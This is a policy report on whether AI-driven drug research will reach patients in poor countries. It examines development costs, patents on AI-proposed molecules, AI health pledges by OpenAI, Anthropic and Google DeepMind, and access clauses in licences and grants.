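*Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs* (Wouters, Berenbrok and colleagues, 2022) compared development costs with treatment prices for 60 drugs that US regulators approved between 2009 and 2018. The development costs were estimates that included failed projects and the return investors expected, and the prices were for a year or course of treatment. The correlation between development costs and list prices at launch was −0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For prices after discounts, which were available for only 20 of the drugs, the correlation was 0.08.

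The researchers conclude that companies charge as much as buyers will pay. This makes sense, because a company has already spent the research money by the time it sets a price, so it would choose the price that earns the most from then on whether it had spent $200 million or $2 billion. The researchers' sample covers only about a sixth of the drugs approved in those years, because companies rarely publish what they spend on each drug.

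But a comparison between drugs can't show what would happen if research became cheaper for everyone. Suppose the drugs for a disease could earn a total of $1.5 billion before development costs, and each new drug costs $900 million to develop. One company could make money, but two splitting the earnings equally would each lose $150 million. If the development cost fell to $300 million, three or four companies might enter and compete on price.

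Rival drugs sometimes bring prices down. AbbVie's rival to Gilead's hepatitis C drugs and Lilly's rival to semaglutide both helped lower US prices, but Wouters and colleagues call the overall evidence mixed. Poorer countries couldn't afford hepatitis C drugs until there was generic competition. Several patented drugs competing for American patients could all remain too expensive for a clinic in Malawi.

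Cheaper research could also make it worthwhile to develop drugs for small markets, but in rich countries such drugs tend to be very expensive. Among the 60 drugs, those for rare diseases cost about 17 times as much at launch as the others, after adjusting for type of treatment and some other features. AI might well produce more treatments for rare diseases, at prices like those of the gene therapies.

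A poor country's market can be small even when it has many patients. Suppose a million people a year needed a new drug and buyers could pay $10 a course more than it cost to make. The company would earn $100 million over ten years, before research costs. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* estimates from clinical trials that the median drug approved in the United States in 2019 had about $150 million in direct research costs. At that cost, the company would lose money even if AI had found the molecule for free. Trials in poorer countries may cost less, but a donor would probably still have to pay for part of them.

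AI could save much more by reducing the number of drugs that fail. In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimate that developing a drug costs $173 million on average, or $516 million including failures. Companies therefore spend about two dollars on failures for every dollar they spend on a successful drug. If AI halved the spending on failures, the total would fall by a third, to $344 million. Adding the cost of tying up investors' money raises the average to $879 million, so faster research would also save money. Too few drugs designed with AI have reached large trials to show whether they fail less often.

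Cheaper research may most clearly benefit non-profit developers such as MMV. They don't need to recover their costs from patients, so a lower cost per project lets them develop more medicines with the same donations.

### Who owns a molecule that AI proposed?

A patent application has to name an inventor, and in the United States the inventor must be human. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2022, when it rejected Stephen Thaler's attempt to name his AI system as an inventor. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its earlier guidance on inventions made with AI. The new guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the usual test for inventorship to the people who used it. An inventor must have conceived the invention, meaning they had a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention.

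A chemist who picks one of the AI's proposals and then changes its structure probably meets that test. The case is harder if someone asks the AI for a drug and files a patent application for whatever it proposes. Courts have usually asked whether the inventor of a compound knew its structure and a way to make it, and it is unclear whether reading both in the AI's output would count as conceiving the compound.

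If no human conceived the molecule, a patent on it would be invalid, and other companies could copy it. Patent examiners normally accept the inventors named on an application, so the problem would most likely come up years later, when a generic company challenged the patent on a profitable drug. For now, most drug programmes involve enough human work that companies can expect to get patents, so AI will not by itself remove the legal monopolies that kept earlier medicines expensive.

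Mass publication could have a larger effect. An invention must be new to get a patent, and AI can generate millions of chemical structures that anyone could post online. Under US law, an earlier publication can block a patent on a compound if a skilled chemist could have made the compound from the description and general knowledge. The publication does not have to show that the compound works as a medicine. A bare list of structures might not block patents on molecules that are hard to make, but AI can increasingly suggest how to make them too. The US patent office asked for public comments on the problem in 2024, and the law is still unsettled.

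If such lists did block patents, generic companies could copy the drugs as soon as they were approved. But a company that expects this may never pay for the trials, and then nobody gets the drug. Companies would keep some protection, because they can patent a new use of a known compound. US law also gives newly approved drugs exclusivity that does not depend on patents. Wouters and colleagues list it as five years for most conventional drugs, seven for rare diseases and 12 for drugs made from living cells. Publishing molecules still makes most sense where a donor or government will pay for the trials, as with malaria.

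### Which diseases AI research serves

Most AI research in medicine takes place far from the patients with the least access to care. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) found 8,532 trials involving AI on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry. Of the trials with a known location, 86% were in Western Europe, North America or East Asia, and under 5% were in Africa, South America or South Asia. Only 1.5% concerned infectious diseases.

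These are mostly trials of AI used in care or data analysis, for example to read scans or predict which patients will get worse. Rokach left out AI-designed drugs whose registry entries did not mention AI, such as rentosertib. The figures are therefore weak evidence of which diseases AI-designed drugs will treat. They may also undercount research in countries that mainly use other registries.

Eye care shows a similar pattern. *Could AI widen global health inequalities?* (International Centre for Eye Health, 2026) reports that China and the United States produced 48% of 6,362 papers on AI in ophthalmology. Many countries with high rates of blindness produced very few. India came third with 431, which suggests that a poorer country can build up this kind of research if it invests in it. These counts do not show who gets to use the technology.

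The mismatch between who takes part in clinical trials and who bears the burden of disease is much older than AI. *Global Inequalities in Clinical Trials Participation* (Lou, Díaz-Faes and colleagues, 2026) compared 36.8 million participants in 62,654 randomised trials with the burden of disease in 182 countries. African countries have 65% of the global burden of HIV, but richer countries supplied 58% of the participants in HIV trials. Differences between countries explained 93.5% of the variation in how well participation matched the burden, while differences between diseases explained only 2.7%.

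A free platform like dd4gh can direct more research towards malaria, but if few hospitals in affected countries can run trials, much of the testing will happen elsewhere. Lou and colleagues therefore recommend investing in laboratories, hospitals and regulators that can serve research on any disease. It is unclear what would work best, because in their analysis research spending, health infrastructure and governance together explained only about 11% of the variation left after accounting for population and national income.

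A drug tested in one population can harm patients in another. Chibale describes how many patients had serious side effects after Zimbabwe adopted the HIV drug efavirenz as a standard treatment in 2015. About 20% of Africans have gene variants that make the body break the drug down slowly, compared with as few as 3% of Europeans and Americans, so the standard dose was in effect too high for many Zimbabwean patients. AI models trained mostly on data from Europeans could lead to similar mistakes, but H3D is using AI to predict which malaria and tuberculosis drugs need different doses in Africa.

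Nearly 76% of trials conducted only in Africa focused on infectious diseases, although non-communicable diseases such as heart disease and diabetes now cause about 38% of deaths in many African countries, according to Gavi's *The bias in medical research*. Hosting more trials would not guarantee access to the medicines tested, since Brazil helped to test lenacapavir and still can't buy the generic.

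### Can AI improve delivery?

AI might help most where health workers are scarce. Britain has about 33 doctors per 10,000 people and Tanzania has 1.3, according to the International Centre for Eye Health. If software let nurses do some specialist work, clinics could diagnose and treat more people without waiting years for new doctors.

The best-known example is software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has recommended it as an alternative to a human reader when screening people aged 15 and over. It is useful where there is an X-ray machine but no radiologist. Patients flagged by the software still need a laboratory test to confirm the disease, then months of treatment if they have it.

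A study in Kenya tested a more general tool, an AI assistant that checked clinicians' notes during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, gave the assistant to some clinicians. Across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study did not find a clear improvement in how patients felt afterwards. OpenAI had a stake in the result. Penda's clinics also had computers, electronic records and medicines in stock, which many rural clinics lack.

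*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reviewed more than 11,000 publications on medical uses of language models. Only 43 had a lead institution in sub-Saharan Africa, and none of those met its standard for trial-grade evidence. Weak evidence is a problem everywhere, since even in Europe, which did best of the main regions, only 3.9% of publications met the standard. In Rokach's registry data, 59% of AI trials either tested software on past records or ran it without letting it affect care.

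The most independent medical AI mainly serves patients who already have good care. Rokach counted 184 trials of systems that can adjust a treatment without a human approving each change, and 68% were for controlling blood sugar. These systems usually need an insulin pump and a continuous glucose sensor. Most people who need insulin in low- and middle-income countries don't get it.

Malaria programmes could use AI to decide where to send bed nets, drugs and vaccines. Donini and colleagues argue that AI could combine data on climate, drug resistance and infections to show where each would do the most good. MMV, where they work, sponsored their article, which includes no results from a programme that has tried this. The idea is plausible, and it would matter more as budgets shrink and programmes have to choose which districts to protect.

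How much AI could raise coverage depends on which step it improves. For hepatitis C, health services have diagnosed about 37% of patients and treated 54% of those, or 20% of all patients. If AI helped raise the share diagnosed to 60%, and the share of those treated stayed the same, coverage would reach 32%. AI could suggest whom to test, but it can't replace the blood test, and health services would still have to pay for the tests, the staff and the extra courses of treatment. HIV testing fell when donors cut funding in 2025, and better software would not have replaced that money.

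## What AI companies have promised

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all promised to pass part of the gains from AI to people who would not otherwise get them. The largest commitment is a $25 billion pledge from OpenAI's non-profit parent. Most of the health money so far is for research, and none of the main commitments pays for medicines in poor countries.

| Commitment | Sum | Form | Period | Step it funds |
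|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's overall pledge | $25 billion | Grants, paid for with OpenAI shares | None stated | Varies, as in the next three rows |
| Its Alzheimer's grants | Over $100 million | Grants | From April 2026 | Discovery |
| Its open datasets | Over $125 million | Grants | From September 2026 | Data |
| Its hepatitis C programme | $100 million | Grant | First target in two years | Delivery, in the United States |
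| Horizon1000 (OpenAI and the Gates Foundation) | $50 million | Money, technology and technical support | To 2028 | Delivery, in Africa |
| Anthropic and the Gates Foundation | $200 million | Grants, usage credits and technical support | Four years | Discovery, data and delivery, plus education and jobs |
| Google DeepMind's AlphaFold | No stated value | Free software and data | Since 2021 | Discovery |

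### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and held a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of the board, announced that the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means making the most of AI while limiting its risks. He gave no deadline and did not say how much each area would get.

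The foundation has to raise this money from its shares, since it began 2025 with only about $14 million. At the end of that year it owned $140.2 billion of OpenAI's equity and had rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The rights are probably the warrant mentioned in OpenAI's *Our structure*, which gives the foundation more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The promised $25 billion is about 18% of what the foundation owns, not counting the warrant. The foundation could keep its promise even if OpenAI lost three-quarters of its value, as long as it could find buyers for the shares.

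It is less certain whether the OpenAI Foundation will pay soon enough. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) said that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. It has kept up with that plan. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), said that by early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million.

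At that pace, the OpenAI Foundation would need almost 17 years to give away $25 billion, and longer if grants for jobs and communities don't count towards the pledge. US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year, or more than $8 billion for a foundation with $167 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so this requirement doesn't apply to it.

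The charity's board decides how much to give and to whom. When OpenAI reorganised, that board had eight directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said one of the seven would leave the company's board within a year. Largely the same people therefore oversee both the company and the charity that would have to sell shares in it.

### Where the foundation's health money goes

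Jacob Trefethen, who used to oversee science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, runs the foundation's life science work, which has three priorities: Alzheimer's disease, public data, and underfunded diseases that kill or disable many people. The third is the most relevant to poor countries, but by mid-September 2026 the foundation had launched full programmes only for the first two. It planned to begin the third with a workshop.

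In *AI for Alzheimer's*, Trefethen announced more than $100 million for six research institutions in April. One partner, the Arc Institute, will expose tissue grown from human cells to different combinations of genetic and environmental risks, then train AI models on the results to find out what drives Alzheimer's. Other teams will design drugs with AI and test them in cells and animals, build open datasets, and look for signs of the disease in blood. Trefethen warns that some of this will fail. Researchers have tested more than 100 Alzheimer's drugs in people since 2000, and almost all either did not work or had unwanted side effects.

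The foundation also wants to test treatments that are already off patent, such as lithium orotate and an older shingles vaccine. Companies have little reason to pay for such trials, but if a donor funded one and the treatment worked, manufacturers could supply it without waiting for a patent to expire. This part of the programme may be the most likely to produce something poor countries can afford. The evidence is still limited, and the lithium result that Trefethen highlights comes from mice.

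The data programme is larger. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in grants for datasets that researchers anywhere can use. OpenADMET will measure how small molecules move through the body, so that AI can learn to predict which ones will fail. CTD Commons will try to obtain and publish the regulatory files on drugs that companies dropped, including animal safety tests and letters from the US Food and Drug Administration. Both projects aim to reduce the high cost of failure, since about 90% of drugs that enter human trials never win approval. If they work, they could help non-profit developers as much as large companies.

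The University of North Carolina gets $40 million of the money for data, according to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026). Its scientists will study hundreds of tumours to improve personalised cancer vaccines, which train the immune system to attack a patient's tumour. The data will be free, but the vaccines may be hard to provide widely. Each one must be made for a single patient, like the gene therapy Casgevy, after the hospital sequences the tumour.

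The foundation has also granted $100 million to the Common Health Coalition, a US health collaborative, to deliver an existing medicine, the hepatitis C cure. Makanju writes in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* that two-thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated more than a decade after the cure arrived. The coalition will give care teams AI tools to find patients who have dropped out of care. The goal is to at least double cure rates in eight states and localities within two years, starting with Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Common Health Coalition secures $100M from OpenAI Foundation*.

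This programme fits the evidence on hepatitis C well, but it operates in one of the richest countries in the world. The Hepatitis Fund's deal for poorer countries collapsed over a shortfall of less than $1 million. At $58 a course, $100 million would buy about 1.7 million courses of the generic drugs, roughly twice the number of people treated worldwide in 2023. Poorer countries would also need help finding patients, which is what the US programme pays for. The coalition plans to extend the programme to HIV prevention and some curable cancers.

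Some of the foundation's money may reach poorer countries through city governments. In October, it announced a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities use AI in public services, including public health. Cities around the world can apply.

### Horizon1000

In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation launched Horizon1000, a $50 million project to bring AI into health care in sub-Saharan Africa (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Gates Foundation, OpenAI unveil $50 million ‘Horizon 1000’ initiative*). They want to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, beginning in Rwanda.

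That works out at $50,000 per clinic. The total includes technology and technical support, so clinics will get less than that in cash. The money might cover computers, training and an internet connection, but it would not keep a clinic supplied with drugs for long. Horizon1000 could therefore improve diagnosis and treatment decisions more than it improves the supply of medicines.

In the study of Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, clinicians made fewer errors when an AI assistant checked their notes. A later trial of another version, AI Consult 2.0, found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results*. The trial could have missed an effect, because many patients with minor illnesses recover whatever the clinician does. But a drop in clinicians' errors is not enough to show that patients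 get better.

### Anthropic and the Gates Foundation

In May 2026 Anthropic announced a four-year, $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation that covers grants, credits for using Claude, and technical support. Anthropic's Beneficial Deployments team provides the credits and engineers. Anthropic did not specify in the announcement how much each partner is contributing or how much of the total is cash.

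The largest share of the money goes to health in low- and middle-income countries. The money also pays for education and for work on farming and jobs, some of it in the United States. If health got half, that would be $25 million a year. Anthropic says it wants to spread the benefits of AI "in areas where markets alone will not".

The research will begin with polio, HPV and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. Scientists will use Claude to screen possible vaccines before testing them in the laboratory, and to look for treatments for HPV and pre-eclampsia. An HPV treatment could be valuable even though a good vaccine exists, because the vaccine does not clear existing infections. A new polio vaccine would help less if vaccinators still could not reach the last unprotected children.

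The partnership also covers delivery. Anthropic and the Gates Foundation plan to help health ministries use their data to assign staff, manage supplies and spot outbreaks. They will also connect Claude to the disease forecasts of the Institute for Disease Modeling, a Gates Foundation research group, so that people without modelling skills can use the forecasts to decide where to send malaria and tuberculosis treatments. These tools could reduce waste and shortages if a ministry has staff and supplies to move around.

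### AlphaFold and Isomorphic Labs

Google DeepMind has already delivered its main contribution, AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Chemists use the shape to look for places where a drug might attach. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2021 the company released the code for AlphaFold 2 and put hundreds of thousands of predictions online in a free database. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins. Researchers and drug companies can use it without Google's permission.

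The release is a model for the OpenAI Foundation's data grants. Mahajan and Trefethen point out that AlphaFold 2 depended on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein shapes that scientists had worked out in the laboratory. They say that many drug discovery programmes now use such predictions and "will likely go on to benefit patients". So most of the benefit to patients is still to come, five years after the release.

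Google's parent company, Alphabet, develops drugs commercially through Isomorphic Labs, which it founded in 2021. Demis Hassabis runs both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind. In January 2024 Isomorphic signed research deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis. The two drugmakers paid a combined $82.5 million upfront and could pay nearly $3 billion more if the projects reach milestones, plus royalties on sales. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic also kept tighter control of AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins interact with drugs and other molecules. They released its code in November 2024, but only for non-commercial use.

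Academics and charities can use much of this technology for free, while Alphabet earns money when drug companies use its best tools. That is a reasonable way to pay for research, but the free release puts no conditions on the resulting medicines. A company that plans to charge $2 million for a gene therapy can use an AlphaFold prediction on the same terms as a team working on a malaria pill.

### A share of drug sales

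OpenAI has considered earning royalties on drugs too. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote that as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery, licensing and "IP-based agreements" would let OpenAI share in the value created. For example, she said on the company's podcast that if a developer licensed OpenAI's technology and its drug succeeded, OpenAI would get "a licensed portion of all its sales" (quoted in 1001rss, *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints*).

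In February 2026 Altman described an arrangement in which OpenAI would cover a drug company's AI costs and "get some royalty" from its discoveries. He said OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026).

Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*, predicted that the idea would fail. One problem is that a drug company that can pay a rival AI company for each use of its model has little reason to give up part of its sales for decades. A small biotech company with no cash might still accept. OpenAI has since begun letting some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task, but the example in The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* is customer support. OpenAI also moved further into drug development in October 2026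 by buying Orchestra Bio, whose AI agents help drug companies manage development programmes, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*.

A royalty doesn't have to keep a medicine from poor countries. A hypothetical 5% royalty would add $3 to a $60 course of treatment. Indian manufacturers pay Gilead a royalty on its hepatitis C drug, and the price still fell below $60. Royalties to OpenAI could also help pay for charity, because the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company.

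But a royalty would give OpenAI a financial interest in high prices. Suppose again that a company can sell a course for $1,000 to 100 patients in a rich country, or for $50 to those patients and 1,000 more in a poor one. A 5% royalty would earn OpenAI $5,000 at the high price but only $2,750 at the low price, even though 11 times as many people would be treated. With tiered pricing, OpenAI would earn $7,500. OpenAI could remove much of the conflict by waiving royalties in poorer countries, but Friar's essay includes no such offer.

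### How firm the promises are

None of these announcements sets a price for a resulting medicine, lists the countries that must be able to buy it, or requires its owner to license generic manufacturers, so a patient group in Malawi could not use them to demand a drug. Unpublished grant contracts may contain terms on price, supply or licensing, and the Gates Foundation has access rules for projects it funds.

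Critics can also object that nobody could enforce the $25 billion pledge. It has no deadline, and it is not a Windfall Clause, a proposed contract that would oblige an AI company to share extreme profits. The donors behind the pneumococcal vaccine fund, by contrast, signed binding agreements. OpenAI responds that the foundation controls the company and has the same mission, and that OpenAI changed its plans after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. This gives the public some protection against misuse of the foundation's assets, but it does not guarantee that any particular sum will go to health or to poor countries.

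The pledge also depends on the value of one company's shares. The foundation will have more to give if OpenAI does well, which Taylor presents as an advantage. However, directors who expect the shares to rise will always have a reason to delay selling, even though people who are ill need the money now. The foundation could reduce the risk by selling some shares early and setting the cash aside for health.

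A company normally values usage credits at the price it charges customers, which can be well above what it costs to run the model. Valuing donated medicines at their list price creates a similar gap. At the US list price, Novartis's 100 free doses of Zolgensma a year would count as a $210 million gift, more than the whole Anthropic partnership. Credits are useful to a scientist who needs computing, but a clinic cannot pay a nurse with them. They may also make partners dependent on one supplier.

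In *Beneficial Deployments*, Anthropic describes free tools for health ministries that will work with other companies' models, and promises to report candidly on results. The OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 US non-profits in October and lets them use any company's AI or none, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026).

Even generous support for AI may not make up for cuts to global health funding. The Gates Foundation is committing at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, says that more efficient services cannot replace the billions that governments have cut from global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). International funding for HIV alone fell by $1.5 billion in 2025, more than the OpenAI Foundation approved for all purposes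 in eight months. The OpenAI Foundation is rich enough to fill some of these gaps. Gavi's $3 billion shortfall for 2026 to 2030 equals about 2% of the value of the OpenAI shares that the foundation held at the end of 2025.

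## Terms that would make a promise reach patients

An AI company seldom owns the medicine its model helps find. If chemists at a drug company use Claude to choose a molecule, the drug company applies for the patent, pays for the trials, decides where to register the medicine and sets the price. Anthropic only supplies a tool. An AI company that wants a medicine to reach patients in Malawi therefore has to get the medicine's owner to accept access terms, which are contract clauses on price, territory, supply and registration.

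### Where an AI company has leverage

| Point of leverage | What the AI company could require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Its own drug projects | Low prices, generic licences and early registration in poorer countries | Few AI companies have such projects |
| Equity or royalties | Access terms in return for the money, or for giving up royalties on sales in poorer countries | A small investor has little influence, and royalties reward high prices |
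| Free research credits | A plan for access and a licence covering poorer countries | Computing is a small part of the cost of a new drug |
| Foundation grants | A full set of access terms, passed on to later owners | Grants often end before the large trials |
| Contracts with paying customers | A plan for access by the time of first approval | The customer can switch to another AI company |

Customer contracts cover the most drug research but give the least leverage. AI companies already forbid some uses of their models, so a condition about medicines would not be legally new. But a drug company that disliked it could use a rival's model or download a free one. The condition would be harder to avoid if all the leading AI companies adopted it, although competition law might limit how far they could coordinate.

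Universities have faced the same problem for decades, because they make early discoveries that other organisations turn into products. Boro, Umoh and colleagues (2026), in *Global Access Policy*, reviewed how British universities and research funders handle it. They conclude that a university's leverage is greatest early in development, before a company has spent much on the product. But terms agreed early are also the easiest to lose. The British research charity Wellcome found that access to the products it funds often depends, years later, on companies that have no contract with it. Early terms therefore have to bind everyone who later acquires the medicine.

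### The Gates Foundation's clauses

The Gates Foundation has attached access conditions to its grants since 2003. It published its standard wording in the Gates Foundation's *Humanitarian License Frequently Asked Questions* (2018). The main clauses work as follows:

- **Global access.** The grantee must share what it learns promptly and make the resulting products available at an affordable price to the people most in need in developing countries. This duty continues after the grant ends.
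- **Humanitarian licence.** The grantee gives the foundation a permanent, royalty-free right to make and sell the products for that purpose, and to pass the right on to others. If the grantee charged too much, the foundation could authorise an Indian manufacturer to supply poor countries instead.
- **Background technology.** The licence also covers the grantee's older inventions if the new product contains them or nobody could make it without them.
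- **Transfer.** If the grantee sells the invention, the licence stays in force.
- **Revision.** If the grantee shows that patients would get better access without the licence, the two sides will try in good faith to change or end it.

The grantee can still patent the product, charge royalties and sell it at a high price in rich countries. The Gates Foundation's *Global Access Statement* also requires the grantee to pass the commitments on to its subcontractors, and lets the foundation ask for a written strategy on manufacturing, pricing and distribution.

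An AI company could copy most of this wording without giving away its model. A manufacturer doesn't need the software that found a molecule to make the pill, so the background technology clause wouldn't normally cover the model. The wording's main weakness is that the standard clauses don't define "affordable".

COVID-19 was the hardest test of these agreements. ImpactAlpha's *Linchpin of Gates Foundation’s health strategies, ‘global access agreements’ fail* argues that they failed because the foundation lacked leverage over vaccine makers and rich countries. A right to have a vaccine made is little use when every factory that can make it is already committed to other customers. This criticism applies less to pills, which more manufacturers can make.

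### University licences

Some universities avoid the patent problem by not filing patents in poor countries. Oxford doesn't routinely file there, but it patented the malaria vaccine R21 through Africa's two regional patent organisations so that competitors would not undercut the Serum Institute, which was investing in production. A rule against all patents in Africa might therefore have delayed the vaccine.

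In the best-known success, Yale, which owned the patent on the HIV drug stavudine, renegotiated its licence with Bristol-Myers Squibb. The price in sub-Saharan Africa then fell thirtyfold, according to Boro and colleagues. The new licence probably wasn't the only cause, since Indian companies were pushing down the price of HIV drugs at the same time.

Oxford got AstraZeneca to promise to sell its COVID-19 vaccine at cost, permanently, in the lowest-income countries. The vaccine cost about $4 a dose, less than most of its rivals, and AstraZeneca and its partners had delivered 3 billion doses to 180 countries by the end of 2022. But the contract's definition of developing countries left out more than 30 countries that could have got affordable doses through COVAX. For a time the contract also tied the price to the cost of production, which is rare because manufacturers don't like to reveal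 their costs.

Other licences contain a step-in right, which lets the university or funder take back exclusive rights if the company breaks its access commitments. The University of California uses a gentler clause, which requires the company to write a plan for poorer countries once a product looks likely to reach the market. The plan must include dates and list the countries the company does not intend to supply, but the company can choose its own methods. The university can use the list to identify which countries need another supplier.

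Wellcome sometimes takes a share of a product's revenue and then offers to give it up in return for better access. OpenAI could do the same with the drug royalties it has considered. A company that owed OpenAI 5% of its sales might agree to license generic manufacturers if OpenAI gave up part of its royalty.

Evidence that these policies lower prices is still limited, as Boro and colleagues acknowledge. Universities rarely publish their licences in full, so outsiders can't check how often companies have broken them or whether the universities responded. Boro and colleagues interviewed only five people, and the Medicines Patent Pool, which favours such terms, advised them on the draft.

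### Flu viruses and genetic data

Governments have also tried to make companies share the benefits of using biological material. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization's laboratory network, because companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO's members unanimously adopted a compromise, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework.

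Under WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (PIP), countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. In return, companies that make flu vaccines, drugs or tests and use WHO's laboratory network pay an annual contribution. Companies that receive the viruses also sign contracts that reserve part of their future production for WHO or offer other benefits.

PIP has collected $350 million and supported 86 countries, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. WHO has signed more than 100 contracts, which reserve about 11% of future pandemic flu vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits. Nobody knows whether companies would deliver these supplies, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011. A government could also block exports, as India did with COVID-19 vaccines. Even if delivered, 11% of the doses would be far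 less than poorer countries' share of the world's population.

The Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty that WHO members adopted in May 2025, would extend this idea beyond flu. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they made, as they made them, and at least half of that would be a donation. The treaty would also require governments to attach access conditions when they fund research. But countries can't sign it until they agree on an annex on how to share pathogens and the benefits from them.

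WHO member states were supposed to finish the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex by May 2026. In September they were still negotiating over which pathogens it should cover and which laboratories and databases could take part, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). They did not finish it in another round of talks in November, and now aim to do so by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*. The agreement has therefore not yet secured any doses. It may also have limited influence over the largest AI companies, since the United States left WHO in January 2026.

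The Cali Fund has the worst record of these schemes. Scientists once needed a plant or microbe to study its genes, but now they can download many genetic sequences for free. In 2024 governments agreed that large companies that profit from such data should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their turnover into this fund for nature, with half of the money for Indigenous peoples and local communities. The sectors covered include technology as well as drugs and cosmetics, according to Eco-Business' *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*, so an AI company that trains models on genetic data might be expected to pay.

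A preparatory document suggested that these industries could provide $1 billion a year. By the end of 2025 the fund had received $1,000, all from the British company TierraViva AI. It had earned $7 in interest and paid a $10 administration fee, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). By October 2026 the total was $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

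Payments to the Cali Fund are voluntary, and no country has a law that encourages them. EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026) reports that companies fear paying while their competitors don't, or paying twice for the same data. The drug industry's international federation says the fund overlaps with existing law and misjudges how companies use genetic data. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the federation also lobbied for a "radical rethink" of the case for the fund.

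The difference between PIP and the Cali Fund probably comes from control over access. A company that wants a flu virus from WHO's network has to sign a contract first, while anyone can copy a genetic sequence from a public database without one. AI companies can choose whether to keep that control. OpenAI and Anthropic can attach terms to models that customers reach through an account, but Google DeepMind gave up that chance when it released AlphaFold's predictions freely. A free release helps many more scientists, so an AI company has to weigh wide use against influence over what people make.

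### What a contract would need to contain

Past medicines suggest which terms matter most.

| Term | The problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Register the medicine in listed countries by a set date, or lose exclusive rights there | Many generic companies got licences and never launched the drug |
| Include countries by income and number of patients, and update the list | Gilead's lenacapavir licence covers Thailand but not Brazil |
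| Let licensed manufacturers supply any country that issues a compulsory licence | Gilead's licensees may not supply Brazil even then |
| Set the price at audited cost plus a stated margin | "Affordable" can mean almost anything |
| Supply every part of the treatment | Generic makers of lenacapavir have neglected the starter tablets |
| Share manufacturing methods as well as patents | Afrigen had to work out its own process for an mRNA vaccine |
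| Let an independent body enforce the terms | Patients are not a party to the contract |

Even this contract would not guarantee orders, and the hepatitis C deal for poorer countries failed for lack of them. Unitaid tries to avoid this by first agreeing with governments, manufacturers and patient groups on a "target access profile" for a type of product. The profile describes who will use the product, who will approve and supply it, and what it should cost. Where Unitaid has enough leverage, it turns parts of the profile into binding commitments. It wants to secure access to 30 products this way by 2030.

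Donors could also ask now for generic licences on the next HIV prevention products, before the companies know how much those products might earn. Several longer-acting or easier forms may follow the current lenacapavir injection, including a yearly injection and a monthly pill. None had a generic licence in May 2026, according to CHAI's *Lenacapavir and Long-Acting HIV PrEP* (2026).

### The Windfall Clause

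Access terms apply to one medicine at a time. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed a broader commitment, in which an AI company would sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became extremely large compared with the world economy. Signing could win goodwill from governments and staff, and it would cost little at first because most companies don't expect to earn that much.

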